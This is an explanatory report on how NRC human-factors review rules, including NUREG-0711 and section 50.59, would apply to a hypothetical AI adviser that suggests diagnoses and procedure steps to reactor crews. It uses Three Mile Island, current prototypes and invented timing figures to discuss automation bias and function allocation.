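# How the NRC's human-factors review would apply to AI advice for reactor operators

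## Control rooms, operators and the advice software could give

A small licensed crew runs a nuclear power plant's reactor from the main control room, watches for trouble and brings the plant to a safe state when something fails. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, reviews how well control rooms suit the people who work in them. The review draws on human factors engineering (HFE), the practice of designing equipment, procedures and jobs around what people can and cannot do reliably. The NRC's *Human Factors* page lists room layout, alarms, lighting, procedures, communication and training among the things that affect how well operators perform. University groups are now building AI programs that could also affect performance by suggesting to operators what has gone wrong and what to do next. How the NRC would judge such a program depends a good deal on what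 the crew already does without it.

About two thirds of US power reactors are pressurized water reactors. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate loop of water, and the steam drives the turbine. Engineers designed most of the control rooms decades ago around long panels of switches, meters and warning lights. Many plants have since added computer screens, but operators still do much of their work with panels and paper.

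### Who is on shift

Federal rules require a site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, under section 50.54 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Only these licence holders may handle the controls. A senior operator, as the eCFR defines the role, may also direct the licensed work of others. While the reactor is running, one senior operator must be in the control room at all times and a second licensed person must be at the controls.

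The NRC applies this literally. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) described seven lapses to the industry, including one of about 18 seconds, when a supervisor at the Hope Creek plant absent-mindedly walked into the office next door. The agency took enforcement action over some of the seven.

The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text, describes a typical crew, though job titles vary between plants. Its examples come from boiling water reactors, but the positions are much the same at a pressurized water reactor. The shift manager holds a senior licence and is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant. In an emergency, the shift manager makes the declaration and directs the response until a designated manager takes over. The unit supervisor, also a senior operator, commands one reactor and directs the unit operators, who stand at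 the panels and work the controls. Non-licensed operators work out in the plant, checking equipment and turning valves by hand.

The remaining member of the crew is the shift technical advisor, who provides engineering analysis during abnormal and emergency operation, including how heat and water are moving, what the core is doing and what the readings mean together. The NRC created the post after the Three Mile Island accident, and some plants give it to a senior operator with extra training. An AI adviser would do a version of this job, since both give analysis, but not orders, to the people at the controls.

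### Alarms, displays and paper

Most alarms in an older control room are annunciators, small tiles that light up and sound a horn when a reading crosses a set limit. An operator silences the horn, reads the tile aloud and opens its alarm response procedure, a page or two listing the likely causes and the actions to take. The operator also checks the related meters, because a faulty sensor can light a tile.

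For larger jobs, the supervisor reads a written procedure aloud, one step at a time. The operator repeats the step, carries it out and reports the result, and the supervisor marks the step as done. The NRC manual calls the marking "placekeeping" and lists it with other ways to prevent slips, such as having a colleague check an action. NRC inspectors and examiners watch for these habits. They look at how a crew enters and leaves a procedure, whether it takes the steps in order, and how it interprets instruments and alarms.

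The crew works in a loop. An alarm leads an operator to a procedure, the procedure directs the operator to a display, and the display either supports the alarm or casts doubt on it. A new screen that shows a separate assessment of the plant has to fit into that loop, and operators have to look away from something else to read it.

### From an alarm to the emergency procedures

Suppose a main feedwater pump, which sends water to the steam generators, stops at full power. This is a transient, a change in plant conditions that moves the reactor away from steady operation. Alarm tiles light for the pump and then for falling water level in the steam generators. The crew opens the abnormal procedure for lost feedwater and reduces power. If the level keeps falling, the protection system automatically trips the reactor, dropping the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction within seconds.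 The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so the crew must keep cooling it. If pressure in the reactor's own water loop drops too far, safety injection starts, and emergency pumps force water into that loop.

The crew recognises the trip from a lit reactor trip alarm, a rapidly falling neutron reading, and lights showing all the control rods at the bottom. These symptoms are entry conditions for the emergency operating procedures, the written, symptom-based steps that crews follow after a trip or accident. At plants that use the guidelines of the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of utilities with Westinghouse reactors, the first procedure is E-0, "Reactor Trip or Safety Injection".

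According to a copy in the files of Volian (2024), a vendor of procedure software, the purpose of the generic E-0 is for the crew to check that the automatic protection has worked, assess the plant, and pick the right recovery guideline. The steps run in two columns. The left column gives the response the operator should find, such as all the turbine stop valves being closed. The right column gives the action to take if that response is missing, which in this case is to trip the turbine by hand. Operators carry out the first few steps from memory, and the supervisor then reads them aloud to confirm each one.

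If the plant does not need safety injection, the crew then moves to ES-0.1, "Reactor Trip Response". If it does, the crew continues through E-0, checking for a broken steam line, a ruptured steam generator tube and a leak from the reactor's water loop. Each finding leads to its own recovery procedure.

While the supervisor works down these steps, the shift technical advisor typically watches a short set of critical safety functions, such as keeping the reactor shut down, the core cooled and the containment building intact. *Introduction to Emergency Response Procedures*, a 1984 plant handout, describes the same arrangement, with recovery procedures for the fault backed by safety functions. If a function is in serious danger, the crew leaves the recovery procedure and works to restore the function. This fallback, which crews did not have before 1979, lets the crew protect the core even if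 it has not identified the fault.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's water loop rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that it had shut.

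A light on the panel showed whether the valve had electric power to open, but not whether the valve was open. When the power went off, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. It was still open, and water and steam escaped for two hours and 22 minutes.

The crew also had no instrument for the water level over the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's water loop, and that level was high. They feared that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water. The core overheated and partly melted. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

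The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, accepted that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not think that "operator error" explained much. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were where operators could not see them. Training had neglected serious accidents, and an operator could read the relevant procedures as calling for the wrong actions. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor system's supplier had warned, after a similar event, that operators might shut off emergency cooling, but nobody had sent plants new instructions.

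The NRC's changes followed these findings closely. Plants reviewed the design of their control rooms, rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms and added the shift technical advisor. In July 1983 the agency published the minimum-crew rule, which NRC staffing guidance traces directly to the accident. The agency's current review model, NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, comes from the same tradition. It divides an applicant's human factors programme into twelve elements, from managing the programme to monitoring crews once the design is in use.

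This accident supports arguments both for and against AI advice. The commissioners noted that the panel showed pressure and temperature, but gave no direct indication that the two together meant the cooling water was turning to steam. Software could have made that comparison instantly and kept making it while the alarms rang. But software that took its data from the plant would also have received the false valve signal. If it had relied on that signal as the crew did, it would have ranked an open relief valve low on its list and attached a number to that wrong ranking. The outcome would have depended on how much weight the model gave to one wrong reading against several right ones.

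### Awareness, bias, and who acts

Situation awareness is how closely the operators' picture of the plant, now and in the near future, matches its real condition. At Three Mile Island, the crew wrongly believed that the valve was closed and the core was covered. They also misjudged the near future, because they were guarding against too much water while the core was running short of it.

Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight. An operator may act on wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the system did not report it. The second error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

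Operators can also err by ignoring good advice. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, warn that both too much and too little trust in automation can lead to errors. Writing about new, highly automated reactors, they add that awareness can slip when people rarely intervene and then have to take over quickly. They say operators at today's plants already face long quiet periods and sudden heavy demand.

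It also matters to a reviewer whether software advises or acts. Advisory software gives a person a suggestion, and the person decides and moves the switch. Software that acts sends the command itself. For decades, plants have used automatic equipment that acts, such as the protection system that trips the reactor. That system follows fixed logic, which engineers can check against a written specification. A learned model has no such specification for each of its answers, which is one reason not to let it operate the controls.

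Even if the software cannot operate the plant's controls, a crew that accepted every suggestion without checking would in effect let the software choose the actions, and the operators would only add a delay.

### A hypothetical adviser

For example, the owner of an existing pressurized water reactor in the United States might want to add an AI adviser, software with a learned model that suggests a diagnosis or a procedure step but cannot operate equipment. The adviser would have its own screen, separate from the panels. It would read plant data continuously, rank the likely faults with a probability for each, and propose a procedure and a step within it. The alarms, panels and paper procedures would stay as they are.

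In the control room, a few minutes after a trip with safety injection, the software might show a 70 per cent probability of a ruptured steam generator tube, 20 per cent for a leak inside containment, 6 per cent for a broken steam line, and the rest divided among other faults (these numbers are invented). Below the list, it might propose the first step of the tube rupture procedure while the supervisor is still reading E-0 aloud and has not yet reached the check for a ruptured tube.

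If the software's advice is correct, the crew may isolate the damaged steam generator minutes sooner, so less radioactive water leaks through the ruptured tube into the steam system. Wrong advice gives the crew a persuasive reason to abandon the written order of checks, and they may stop looking for the leak. In either case, the software and the written procedure give the supervisor different next steps at the busiest point of the shift.

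After 1979 the industry gave crews a way to protect the core without knowing which accident they were in, but the adviser leads with the name of an accident. Procedure E-0 also sorts faults into types, though it does so through instrument checks that the crew makes, and the crew can see the result of each one.

The model's probabilities also need to be tested. If the model is well calibrated, a fault it rates as 70 per cent likely is present in about seven of every ten such cases. Real accidents are too rare to test this, so the test would have to use simulated ones, and its result would be only as reliable as the simulator and the choice of faults.

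### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Some US plants already use AI tools for paperwork such as searching documents, but the research closest to the hypothetical adviser is aimed at advanced reactors, many of which haven't been built yet. AROMA-GPT, from a group at Texas A&M University, connects a language model to a digital twin, a virtual copy of a reactor that updates in real time. The model can also draw on a store of nuclear documents and use specialised tools. The university's announcement, *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026), describes it as a way to help operators understand what a reactor is doing and to suggest steps, with a person making the decisions. The announcement contains no figures on how often the suggestions are right.

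*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement that the group had tried earlier on real equipment. An operator types a question about a laboratory test loop, the software adds context, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes an answer.

In February, Texas A&M Engineering's *accelerating nuclear engineering research with ai* (2026) described AROMA-GPT as meant for "supervising and controlling" advanced reactors. In April 2026, the university wrote instead of "advisory control" with a human in the loop. These phrases describe very different systems, and a reviewer would want to know which commands, if any, the software can send to the plant.

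There is no such doubt about AutoGraph, because it carries out procedure steps itself. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph*, recorded the names, positions and nesting of the items on the screens of a simulator for a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, and stored them as a graph. Given a line of procedure text, the software finds the matching item in the graph, works out which screens lead to it, and makes the mouse clicks. The team compared it with six graduate students on five short procedures, 29 steps in all, and the software was faster every time.

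This result is narrow. Every step involved looking up a value and checking it against a stated number, without any diagnosis. None of the participants was described as a licensed operator, and the students were competing for a reward for finishing fastest. The experiment shows that software can quickly navigate a digital control room, which older US plants with hard-wired panels do not have.

Another part of the same paper describes something closer to the hypothetical adviser. Xiao and colleagues propose connecting AutoGraph to a fault-diagnosis model from their earlier work. That model feeds a module that generates checklists for the operator. They had trained it on simulator data from seven scenarios, and it identified the initial fault with 100 per cent accuracy. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a scenario outside those seven. The accident at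 Three Mile Island came from a combination of small failures that the industry had not studied.

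## When a control room change comes before NRC reviewers

The owner of the hypothetical reactor might never have to show the adviser to the NRC's human factors staff. US plants make most changes on their own authority and keep records for inspectors to check. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) sets out which changes need NRC approval first, which depends mostly on what the plant's safety analysis relies on. The same software could therefore need a long outside review at one plant and none at another.

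### What binds a plant

A plant's owner is bound only by statutes, NRC regulations, orders and the plant's licence, as the NRC states in a notice at the front of NUREG-0711. An applicant may use a method other than the NUREG-0711 model and argue that it works as well, though following the model is usually easier. NUREG-0711 can become binding if the plant's licence or an order incorporates it.

Under 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), a 1982 regulation, an applicant must give the NRC a control room design that "reflects state-of-the-art human factor principles" before committing to build or revise its control room panels. The regulation does not define the state of the art, so reviewers judge it with the review model in NUREG-0711 and the interface guidelines in NUREG-0700.

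That sentence applies to few plants. It first covered a handful of applications pending in February 1982, for reactors the companies never built. The NRC later extended it to applicants under Part 52, the licensing route it created in 1989, so it covers the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It does not cover a plant that got its licence in the 1970s, as the one in the example might have.

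In December 1982, the NRC told each owner of an older plant to carry out a detailed control room design review, as part of a supplement to its list of post-accident requirements (NUREG-0737). A team that included human factors specialists worked out what operators had to do in an emergency and what information and controls they needed. The team compared those needs with what was on the panels and surveyed the room against the first edition of NUREG-0700. It recorded each mismatch as a human engineering discrepancy, decided which ones to fix, and checked that the fixes caused no new problems. Orders and licence conditions then made the owners' commitments binding.

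That review was a one-time exercise. An owner who changes the control room today should not undo those corrections, but no general rule requires the owner to repeat the review for each new screen.

### The test in section 50.59

Every plant has a final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and shows that it can withstand a set of accidents. Section 50.59 lets the owner change the plant or procedures described in that report without asking the NRC first, if the change passes a test. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the standard guide to the test, NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in 2000.

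The owner's engineers first check whether a more specific rule governs the change, such as the one for emergency plans. They also check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence. If it would, the owner needs a licence amendment.

The engineers then screen the change by deciding whether it could adversely affect a design function, meaning something the safety analysis report relies on equipment or people to do. They also check for adverse effects on how the plant performs or controls that function, and on the analyses showing that it works. If they find none, they write down why and go ahead with the change.

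A change that does not screen out goes to a full evaluation, which consists of eight questions. A yes to any of them means the owner must apply for an amendment. Would the change:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
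4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover?
6. make possible a malfunction of equipment important to safety with a result that the report does not cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to establish the plant's safety?

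The regulation does not define "minimal," but NEI 96-07 gives criteria. An increase in radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, subject to a cap.

None of the eight questions mentions operators, so human performance counts only through its effect on accidents, equipment and doses. The owner's staff answer the questions and send the NRC a summary of their evaluations at least every two years. Changes that screened out don't normally appear in the summary, although inspectors sample those records too.

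### How the guidance treats interfaces

NEI 96-07 treats some changes as adverse almost by default, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one. Its supplement, Appendix D, covers digital equipment, and the NRC has endorsed it in its own guide to section 50.59 since 2020. The appendix is therefore an accepted way to apply the rule to digital changes, though owners may justify another.

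Appendix D has a two-step check for changes to the human-system interface, meaning the alarms, displays, controls and job aids operators use to run the plant. The engineer first identifies which of four general tasks the change involves: monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning, or carrying out the response. The engineer then judges whether the change makes any of those tasks harder. Appendix D's examples of harm include a greater chance of operating something wrongly, more difficulty evaluating conditions, and a longer time to respond. Such harm counts as adverse only if it affects a design function described in the safety analysis report.

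This check makes sense for a touch screen that replaces a row of meters, because the engineer can compare the new way of reading a value with the old one. An AI adviser is harder to compare because it leaves the meters in place and adds advice about their readings.

### The adviser as a reference tool

Suppose the owner installs the adviser only for reference. It receives plant data through a one-way link, no procedure mentions it, and the safety analysis still assumes that the crew will find a ruptured tube with the existing instruments and E-0.

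The equipment part of the screening is simple because the software cannot send anything back to the plant. On the interface side, the adviser affects situation assessment and response planning, so wrong advice could make conditions harder to evaluate and slow the crew down. But the owner can argue that the alarms, panels and procedures have not changed, and that crews will be trained to check every suggestion against them. On that reasoning, the adviser screens out and the record stays at the plant.

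The weak point is the assumption that crews will keep checking as carefully as they did before the screen was installed. The rule doesn't require a simulator trial to support that assumption. An engineer who gave more weight to automation bias could use the same guidance and conclude that the effect is adverse. The owner would then have to answer the eight questions about the adviser, but might still answer no to all of them.

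Unlike a meter, an AI model can be retrained, and the new version may give different advice on the same data, so the owner ought to screen each version as a new change. If the owner screened only the first version and treated later ones as routine software maintenance, it would be relying on a screening of a model the plant no longer runs.

### The adviser in the safety analysis

Suppose the plant's analysis gives operators 30 minutes to isolate a ruptured steam generator, and the owner wants to cut that to 15, which would lower the calculated release. In simulator trials, crews take 11 minutes with the adviser and 22 without it. (These numbers are invented.) Isolating the generator is a credited action, meaning one that the safety analysis relies on, and crews would need the software to do it within 15 minutes.

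This version clearly does not screen out, but crediting an operator action does not in itself require NRC approval. Under NEI 96-07, the added likelihood of a malfunction can still count as minimal if the owner meets several conditions. The procedures and training must cover the action and its time limit. The owner must have shown that crews can finish in time under a realistic workload, and must have considered the effects on other systems and how crews would recover from a credible error.

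Recovery is the difficult condition for an AI adviser to meet. A crew that isolates the wrong steam generator leaves the leak open and loses a healthy generator that it needs for cooling. The crew then has to notice the mistake while the screen may still show the wrong answer.

Question 6 is the most likely to be answered yes. Once the analysis depends on the adviser, the software is arguably important to safety, and it can fail by naming the wrong generator with high confidence. A safety analysis report written before the adviser existed is unlikely to cover that failure. The owner's reason for wanting 15 minutes could also require NRC review on its own. The licence limits both the radioactivity in the reactor's water and the power level, so using the lower release to justify raising either limit would take an amendment.

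Human factors reviewers would therefore probably see the credited adviser but not the reference tool. This difference is a concern because the screen and its errors would be the same in both control rooms, and a crew might rely on the reference tool just as heavily. The outcome under Section 50.59 depends on what the owner claims for the software, so an owner who wants a quick installation has good reason to claim very little.

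### How deep the review goes

NRC staff judge applications using the agency's Standard Review Plan. Chapter 18, which covers human factors, treats new plants, control room modifications, and changes to important human actions separately. Important human actions are the operator actions that risk or accident analysis shows to matter most for safety. Reviewers check a new plant against all twelve elements of NUREG-0711. For a modification, they select the elements that the change affects and review the change more closely if it is extensive, unfamiliar or risky.

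A separate report, NUREG-1764, helps reviewers decide how closely to examine changes to operator actions. The reviewer uses the plant's risk model to see how much the change adds to the chance of core damage, and how much that chance would rise if operators failed at the action. After adjusting for things the model handles badly, the reviewer places the action in one of three levels. The reviewer checks Level I actions against most of the NUREG-0711 elements and gives Level II actions a narrower review. For Level III, the reviewer does little more than confirm that the action belongs in that level.

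Isolating a ruptured steam generator often ranks high in the risk models of pressurized water reactors, so the credited adviser would probably fall under Level I or II. The reviewer would then examine how the owner had divided the work between crew and software, along with the interface, procedures and training. The reviewer would probably also want a simulator validation.

Chapter 18 also has guidance on credited manual actions, which compares the time available with the time the crew needs. In the invented case, the crew has 15 minutes and needs 11 with the adviser, a margin of four minutes. Without the adviser, the crew finishes seven minutes too late. A reviewer would want both figures, since software goes down for maintenance and screens fail. The plant might end up having to treat the adviser as required equipment, with a limit on how long it could run at power while the adviser was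 out of service, as it has for pumps and valves.

### Scalable reviews under Part 53

Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules designed for many kinds of reactor, took effect in April 2026. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2023) is a draft of DRO-ISG-2023-03, the staff guidance for Part 53. The staff were concerned that NUREG-0711, which they had developed for large light-water reactors, would be disproportionate for small or highly automated ones.

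Under Chapter 18, a reviewer starts with the twelve elements and drops those that do not apply. Under the draft, the reviewer first describes how people will operate the plant and identifies the features that are novel, important to safety or likely to cause trouble for operators. The reviewer then chooses which human factors activities to examine and which standards to use. The staff expected the result for a conventional large reactor to look much like a Chapter 18 review.

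The draft covers applications under Part 53, so it would not apply to an AI adviser at an existing plant. It would still suit one quite well, because an adviser is the kind of novel feature that the targeting step should pick out. The requirements the draft was based on also included an explicit analysis of function allocation, the division of functions between people and automation, while the older rules have only the general sentence about human factor principles.

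### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, following an executive order of May 2025, the NRC proposed rewriting much of its reactor licensing rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make two changes to section 50.59. Owners could use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase under questions 1 and 2. They could also change analysis methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models. The second change concerns the calculations behind the safety analysis, so it would matter little to an AI adviser in the control room.

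The numerical limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert panel that advises the Commission. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, and less than 5 in 100 million to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant's total risk would also have to stay under fixed ceilings.

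For a rough calculation, again with invented figures, suppose tube ruptures happen four times in 1,000 reactor-years and a failure to isolate the generator leads to core damage one time in 100. If the adviser raises the crew's chance of failing to isolate it by *p*, the core damage frequency rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × *p*. That increase stays under the limit if *p* is below 1.25 percentage points. But a ruptured tube gives radioactive material a path around the containment building, so core damage in this accident could also count as a large early release. The limit on *p* would then fall to 0.125 percentage points, or one extra failure in 800 ruptures.

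No practical number of simulator runs could measure a difference that small. The owner would have to estimate it, and the result would depend on that estimate. The proposal requires the owner to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, regardless of the numbers. ACRS found little guidance on how an owner should judge either one, and recommended that NRC staff look closely at those judgements in their first audits and inspections of changes that owners approve for themselves. The judgement about defence in depth is the important one for an AI adviser, because automation bias could remove one of the layers, the crew's independent check. Question 6 would still apply.

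The proposal does not appear to change the human factors requirement. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 key provisions, none of which deals with human factors. The proposal would let applicants offer alternatives to prescriptive acceptance criteria, but the 1982 sentence is already so general that few would need an alternative.

Comments on the proposal closed on August 31. In October the NRC issued a final rule under the same executive order, but it covers reactor designs that the Energy or War departments have already authorised. The agency had proposed another broad set of changes in September. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), these would allow more flexibility in licensing control room staff and revise how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. That revision could matter if the agency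 ever wanted to require human factors reviews of AI advisers already in use.

NRC guidance is moving towards letting owners approve more digital changes themselves. In November the agency asked for comments on a draft that would remove wording seen as barring owners from using section 50.59 for digital changes to the reactor protection system. The agency thinks that wording gave a mistaken impression, Headwaters Wire reported in *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). If owners can replace the system that trips the reactor without prior approval, at least in some cases, they will struggle to see why a separate advisory screen should need approval.

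The NRC does not appear to have issued guidance for plant owners specifically on AI. Its page on the subject, updated on November 5, 2026, now mostly uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The page describes research, workshops and a 2024 paper of principles written with the Canadian and British regulators. It also describes an October 2024 assessment of the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification or more guidance might help. For now, reviewers would judge a learned model with the same documents they use for any other operator aid.

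## The analyses a reviewer would ask for

If the owner asks the NRC to credit the adviser, the human factors staff will want a written analysis before they watch a crew in a simulator. The owner has to set out who does what, how long it takes, and which actions matter most for safety. This analysis can reveal a task that nobody planned for or a deadline that the crew can't meet. It is much less reliable for predicting how often a busy crew will accept a wrong answer, because many of its estimates come from expert judgement or from experience with other equipment.

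### The twelve elements

The NRC arranges the twelve elements of NUREG-0711 in four stages.

Planning and analysis:

1. HFE programme management (the team, its authority and its plan)
2. Operating experience review (problems with earlier, similar systems)
3. Functional requirements analysis and function allocation
4. Task analysis
5. Staffing and qualifications
6. Treatment of important human actions

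Design:

7. Human-system interface design
8. Procedure development
9. Training programme development

Verification and validation:

10. Human factors verification and validation (checks against guidelines, and simulator tests)

Implementation and operation:

11. Design implementation (whether the plant installed what it tested)
12. Human performance monitoring

NUREG-0711 doesn't specify which of its elements apply to which kinds of change, so for a modification the reviewer has to choose. The credited adviser would probably need most of them, because it alters how the crew reaches a diagnosis, has its own screen, proposes procedure steps, and can change after installation whenever someone retrains it. Programme management might need only a short plan. The owner should still plan the changeover, since a half-finished change can make different demands on operators than either the old control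 room or the new one.

The human factors staff would judge only part of this. Other NRC reviewers handle procedures and training under Chapter 13 of the Standard Review Plan, and NUREG-0711 includes criteria for those two areas only as information.

For most of the analysis elements, the owner can submit either finished results or an implementation plan that describes the method step by step. A plan makes more sense for an AI adviser because there is so little precedent for learned models that the owner would want to hear objections to the method before spending a year on it.

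### Who does what

Function allocation begins with what the plant has to do. The NRC's illustration starts from the goal of safety and goes down through removing heat from the reactor, one process for doing that, and the pressure relief system, to a single relief valve. For each high-level function the owner lists the conditions that show the plant needs it, and the readings that show it is available, running, working, and safe to stop. The owner then gives each function one of five levels of automation:

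- **Manual control:** people do all of it.
- **Shared operation:** automation does some parts and people do the rest.
- **Operation by consent:** automation takes over when people direct it to, and they supervise it closely.
- **Operation by exception:** automation runs by itself except in predefined situations that call for a person.
- **Fully automatic:** no one has to act. This level includes passive features that work by physics alone.

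Isolating a ruptured steam generator means closing valves, and operators close them with or without the adviser. An owner could therefore write "manual control" in both columns and report that nothing has moved. That would be accurate about who acts on the plant, but the levels say little about who works out what to do. The four operator tasks in the industry's screening guidance for digital changes bring out the difference:

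| Task in a tube rupture | Today | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Alarms alert the crew, and operators read the meters | The same, with software also reading its inputs continuously |
| Situation assessment | The crew works through the checks in E-0 | Software ranks the faults, and the crew checks the ranking |
| Response planning | The supervisor picks a recovery procedure from the results of the checks | Software proposes a procedure and step, and the supervisor accepts or refuses |
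| Carrying out the response | Operators close the valves | Operators close the valves |

The two middle tasks go from manual control to something like shared operation. If the supervisor habitually accepts proposals, response planning starts to look like operation by exception, although the software hasn't changed. According to NRC slides, the principles paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators sorts AI by the significance of a failure as well as by autonomy. The second scale is useful because an adviser could rank low on autonomy and still rank high on significance.

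The owner also has to give a technical basis for each allocation. The NRC's examples of good reasons to automate include a very short response time, constant repetition, and a need for very precise control. A job should stay with people when it needs human knowledge and judgement, or when they must stay involved to understand the plant well enough to step in. Diagnosing a ruptured tube takes minutes, comes up very rarely and calls for judgement, so on these criteria it belongs with the crew. The owner's best argument is speed, since crews in the invented trials took 11 minutes with the adviser and 22 without it. A reviewer would have to weigh the time saved against what the crew loses by not working out the answer itself.

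Criterion 6 of the function allocation section (4.4) is probably the most important one for an AI adviser. Under it, the owner must count both the jobs that people do directly and the work of monitoring automatic functions, detecting when those functions degrade or fail, and taking manual control when necessary.

Operators already perform this duty with an ordinary level controller. When they see the water level drift from its set value, they switch to manual and move the valve. An AI adviser has no set value. A clock on the screen can reveal a frozen data feed, but if the adviser ranks the wrong fault first, the screen looks normal. The crew can find the error only by making the diagnosis from the instruments, which is much the same work the adviser was supposed to take over. Taking manual control would mean resuming the diagnosis partway through an accident, with the wrong answer still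 in mind.

For changes to existing plants, the owner should also revise the function allocation if the change is likely to move safety functions between people and plant systems. The same criterion covers any change in the role of personnel and its effect on their other responsibilities, so a reviewer could apply it even to an adviser that moves no valves. The owner should also look at new links between plant systems, such as shared data networks, because they can matter when a crew diagnoses a malfunction. An adviser that draws on dozens of systems could go wrong because of a fault in any of them.

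The guidance is not easy to apply to older plants. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, a conference paper that drew on discussions with a utility, discusses the difficulty of interpreting it for major modifications.

Part of the difficulty is that a control room crew is a team. Most allocation methods compare one person's abilities with one machine's, according to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review, points out that dividing up work creates new work, because the parties then have to coordinate. Each party must be able to handle all its tasks at once, including coordination, and many of the problems may appear only in simulation or real operation. The AI adviser would add jobs that don't exist today. Someone would have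 to read its suggestions aloud, someone would have to check them, and the supervisor would have to decide when to interrupt E-0 to discuss them.

*Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) makes another proposal that would help with the supervisor's part. The analysis would mark decision points, where someone has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where someone identifies the consequences of a decision. In a tube rupture, the obvious decision point is when the crew leaves E-0 for the tube rupture procedure. The owner could state in advance that the supervisor makes that decision and specify which readings the supervisor must have heard first.

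There is a modest precedent for doing this at an operating plant. Kovesdi, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Prototype Design, Analysis, and Results for a Liquid Radiological Waste Control Room*, describe work for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, which planned to replace the control boards for its liquid waste system with digital displays. The researchers expected the operators' role to change only slightly. For example, some readings would come straight to the control room, so operators would no longer have to enter controlled areas to get them. To plan their prototype, the researchers drew an operational sequence diagram, a chart of every interaction in a chosen procedure. They note that a team can instead draw one after the final design, to find functions that the redesign has moved. They also wrote a "crosswalk" that matched each piece of their work to the results that NUREG-0711 calls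 for.

The same chart for a tube rupture, drawn with and without the adviser, would be sensible to give a reviewer. But Palo Verde's was an easier case, because the waste control room is less strictly regulated than the main one and the new displays did not diagnose accidents.

### What it takes to check a suggestion

Task analysis identifies what people need in order to do each job that function allocation leaves to them. The NRC wants owners to include the use of automated support aids, such as computer-based procedures, and the task of identifying when automation has failed. Both apply to an AI adviser, which is an automated support aid that can fail.

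An operator checking the adviser's claim of a 70 per cent chance of a ruptured tube needs readings that would look different if the claim were wrong. Radiation in the steam lines or the condenser exhaust suggests a ruptured tube. A water level that keeps rising in one steam generator after operators have cut its feedwater suggests that the rupture is in that generator. Pressure, radiation and water level inside containment should be normal, since a leak there would raise them. Steam pressure should hold in every generator, since a broken steam line would lower it. The crew uses much the same readings in E-0, and in an older plant they are on the panels, away from the adviser's screen.

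For each task, the owner should record the readings and their accuracy, the kind of decision, the communication between crew members, the workload, and any overlap with other tasks. Tasks overlap here because the operator who checks the suggestion is also the one the supervisor is calling on for the next step of E-0.

The next analysis is the time estimate. Suppose that closing the valves takes six minutes either way (this split is invented, like the totals). Diagnosis then takes 16 minutes with E-0 alone and five with the adviser, including two to notice and read the suggestion and three to check it. The 11-minute saving comes entirely from replacing a long set of checks with a short one. If the crew checked the suggestion as thoroughly as E-0 requires, the adviser would save no time. So the owner has to justify the three minutes by showing which checks the crew can safely leave out.

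The estimate should also cover wrong suggestions. If the crew rejects one after five minutes and only then starts E-0, it isolates the generator at 27 minutes, 12 minutes past the proposed limit. One operator could continue with E-0 while another checks the screen, which would reduce the delay but split a small crew. If the adviser were wrong one time in 20, the average time would rise only from 11 minutes to 11.8. But averages are little use to a reviewer, who needs confidence that the crew can meet the limit in the accident that the safety analysis assumes.

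The NRC's criteria for important human actions make it hard to hide these problems. The time available must come from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The time required must come from a documented sequence of actions, detailed enough to include mental steps such as diagnosis. The sequence may rely only on displays that would be working at the time. When experts supply the estimates, the owner should use techniques that limit bias, and should add a margin and justify its size.

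The estimate must also leave time for the applicable steps of the emergency operating procedures. If the 11 minutes depend on leaving E-0 early, the owner is proposing to change E-0 and should say so.

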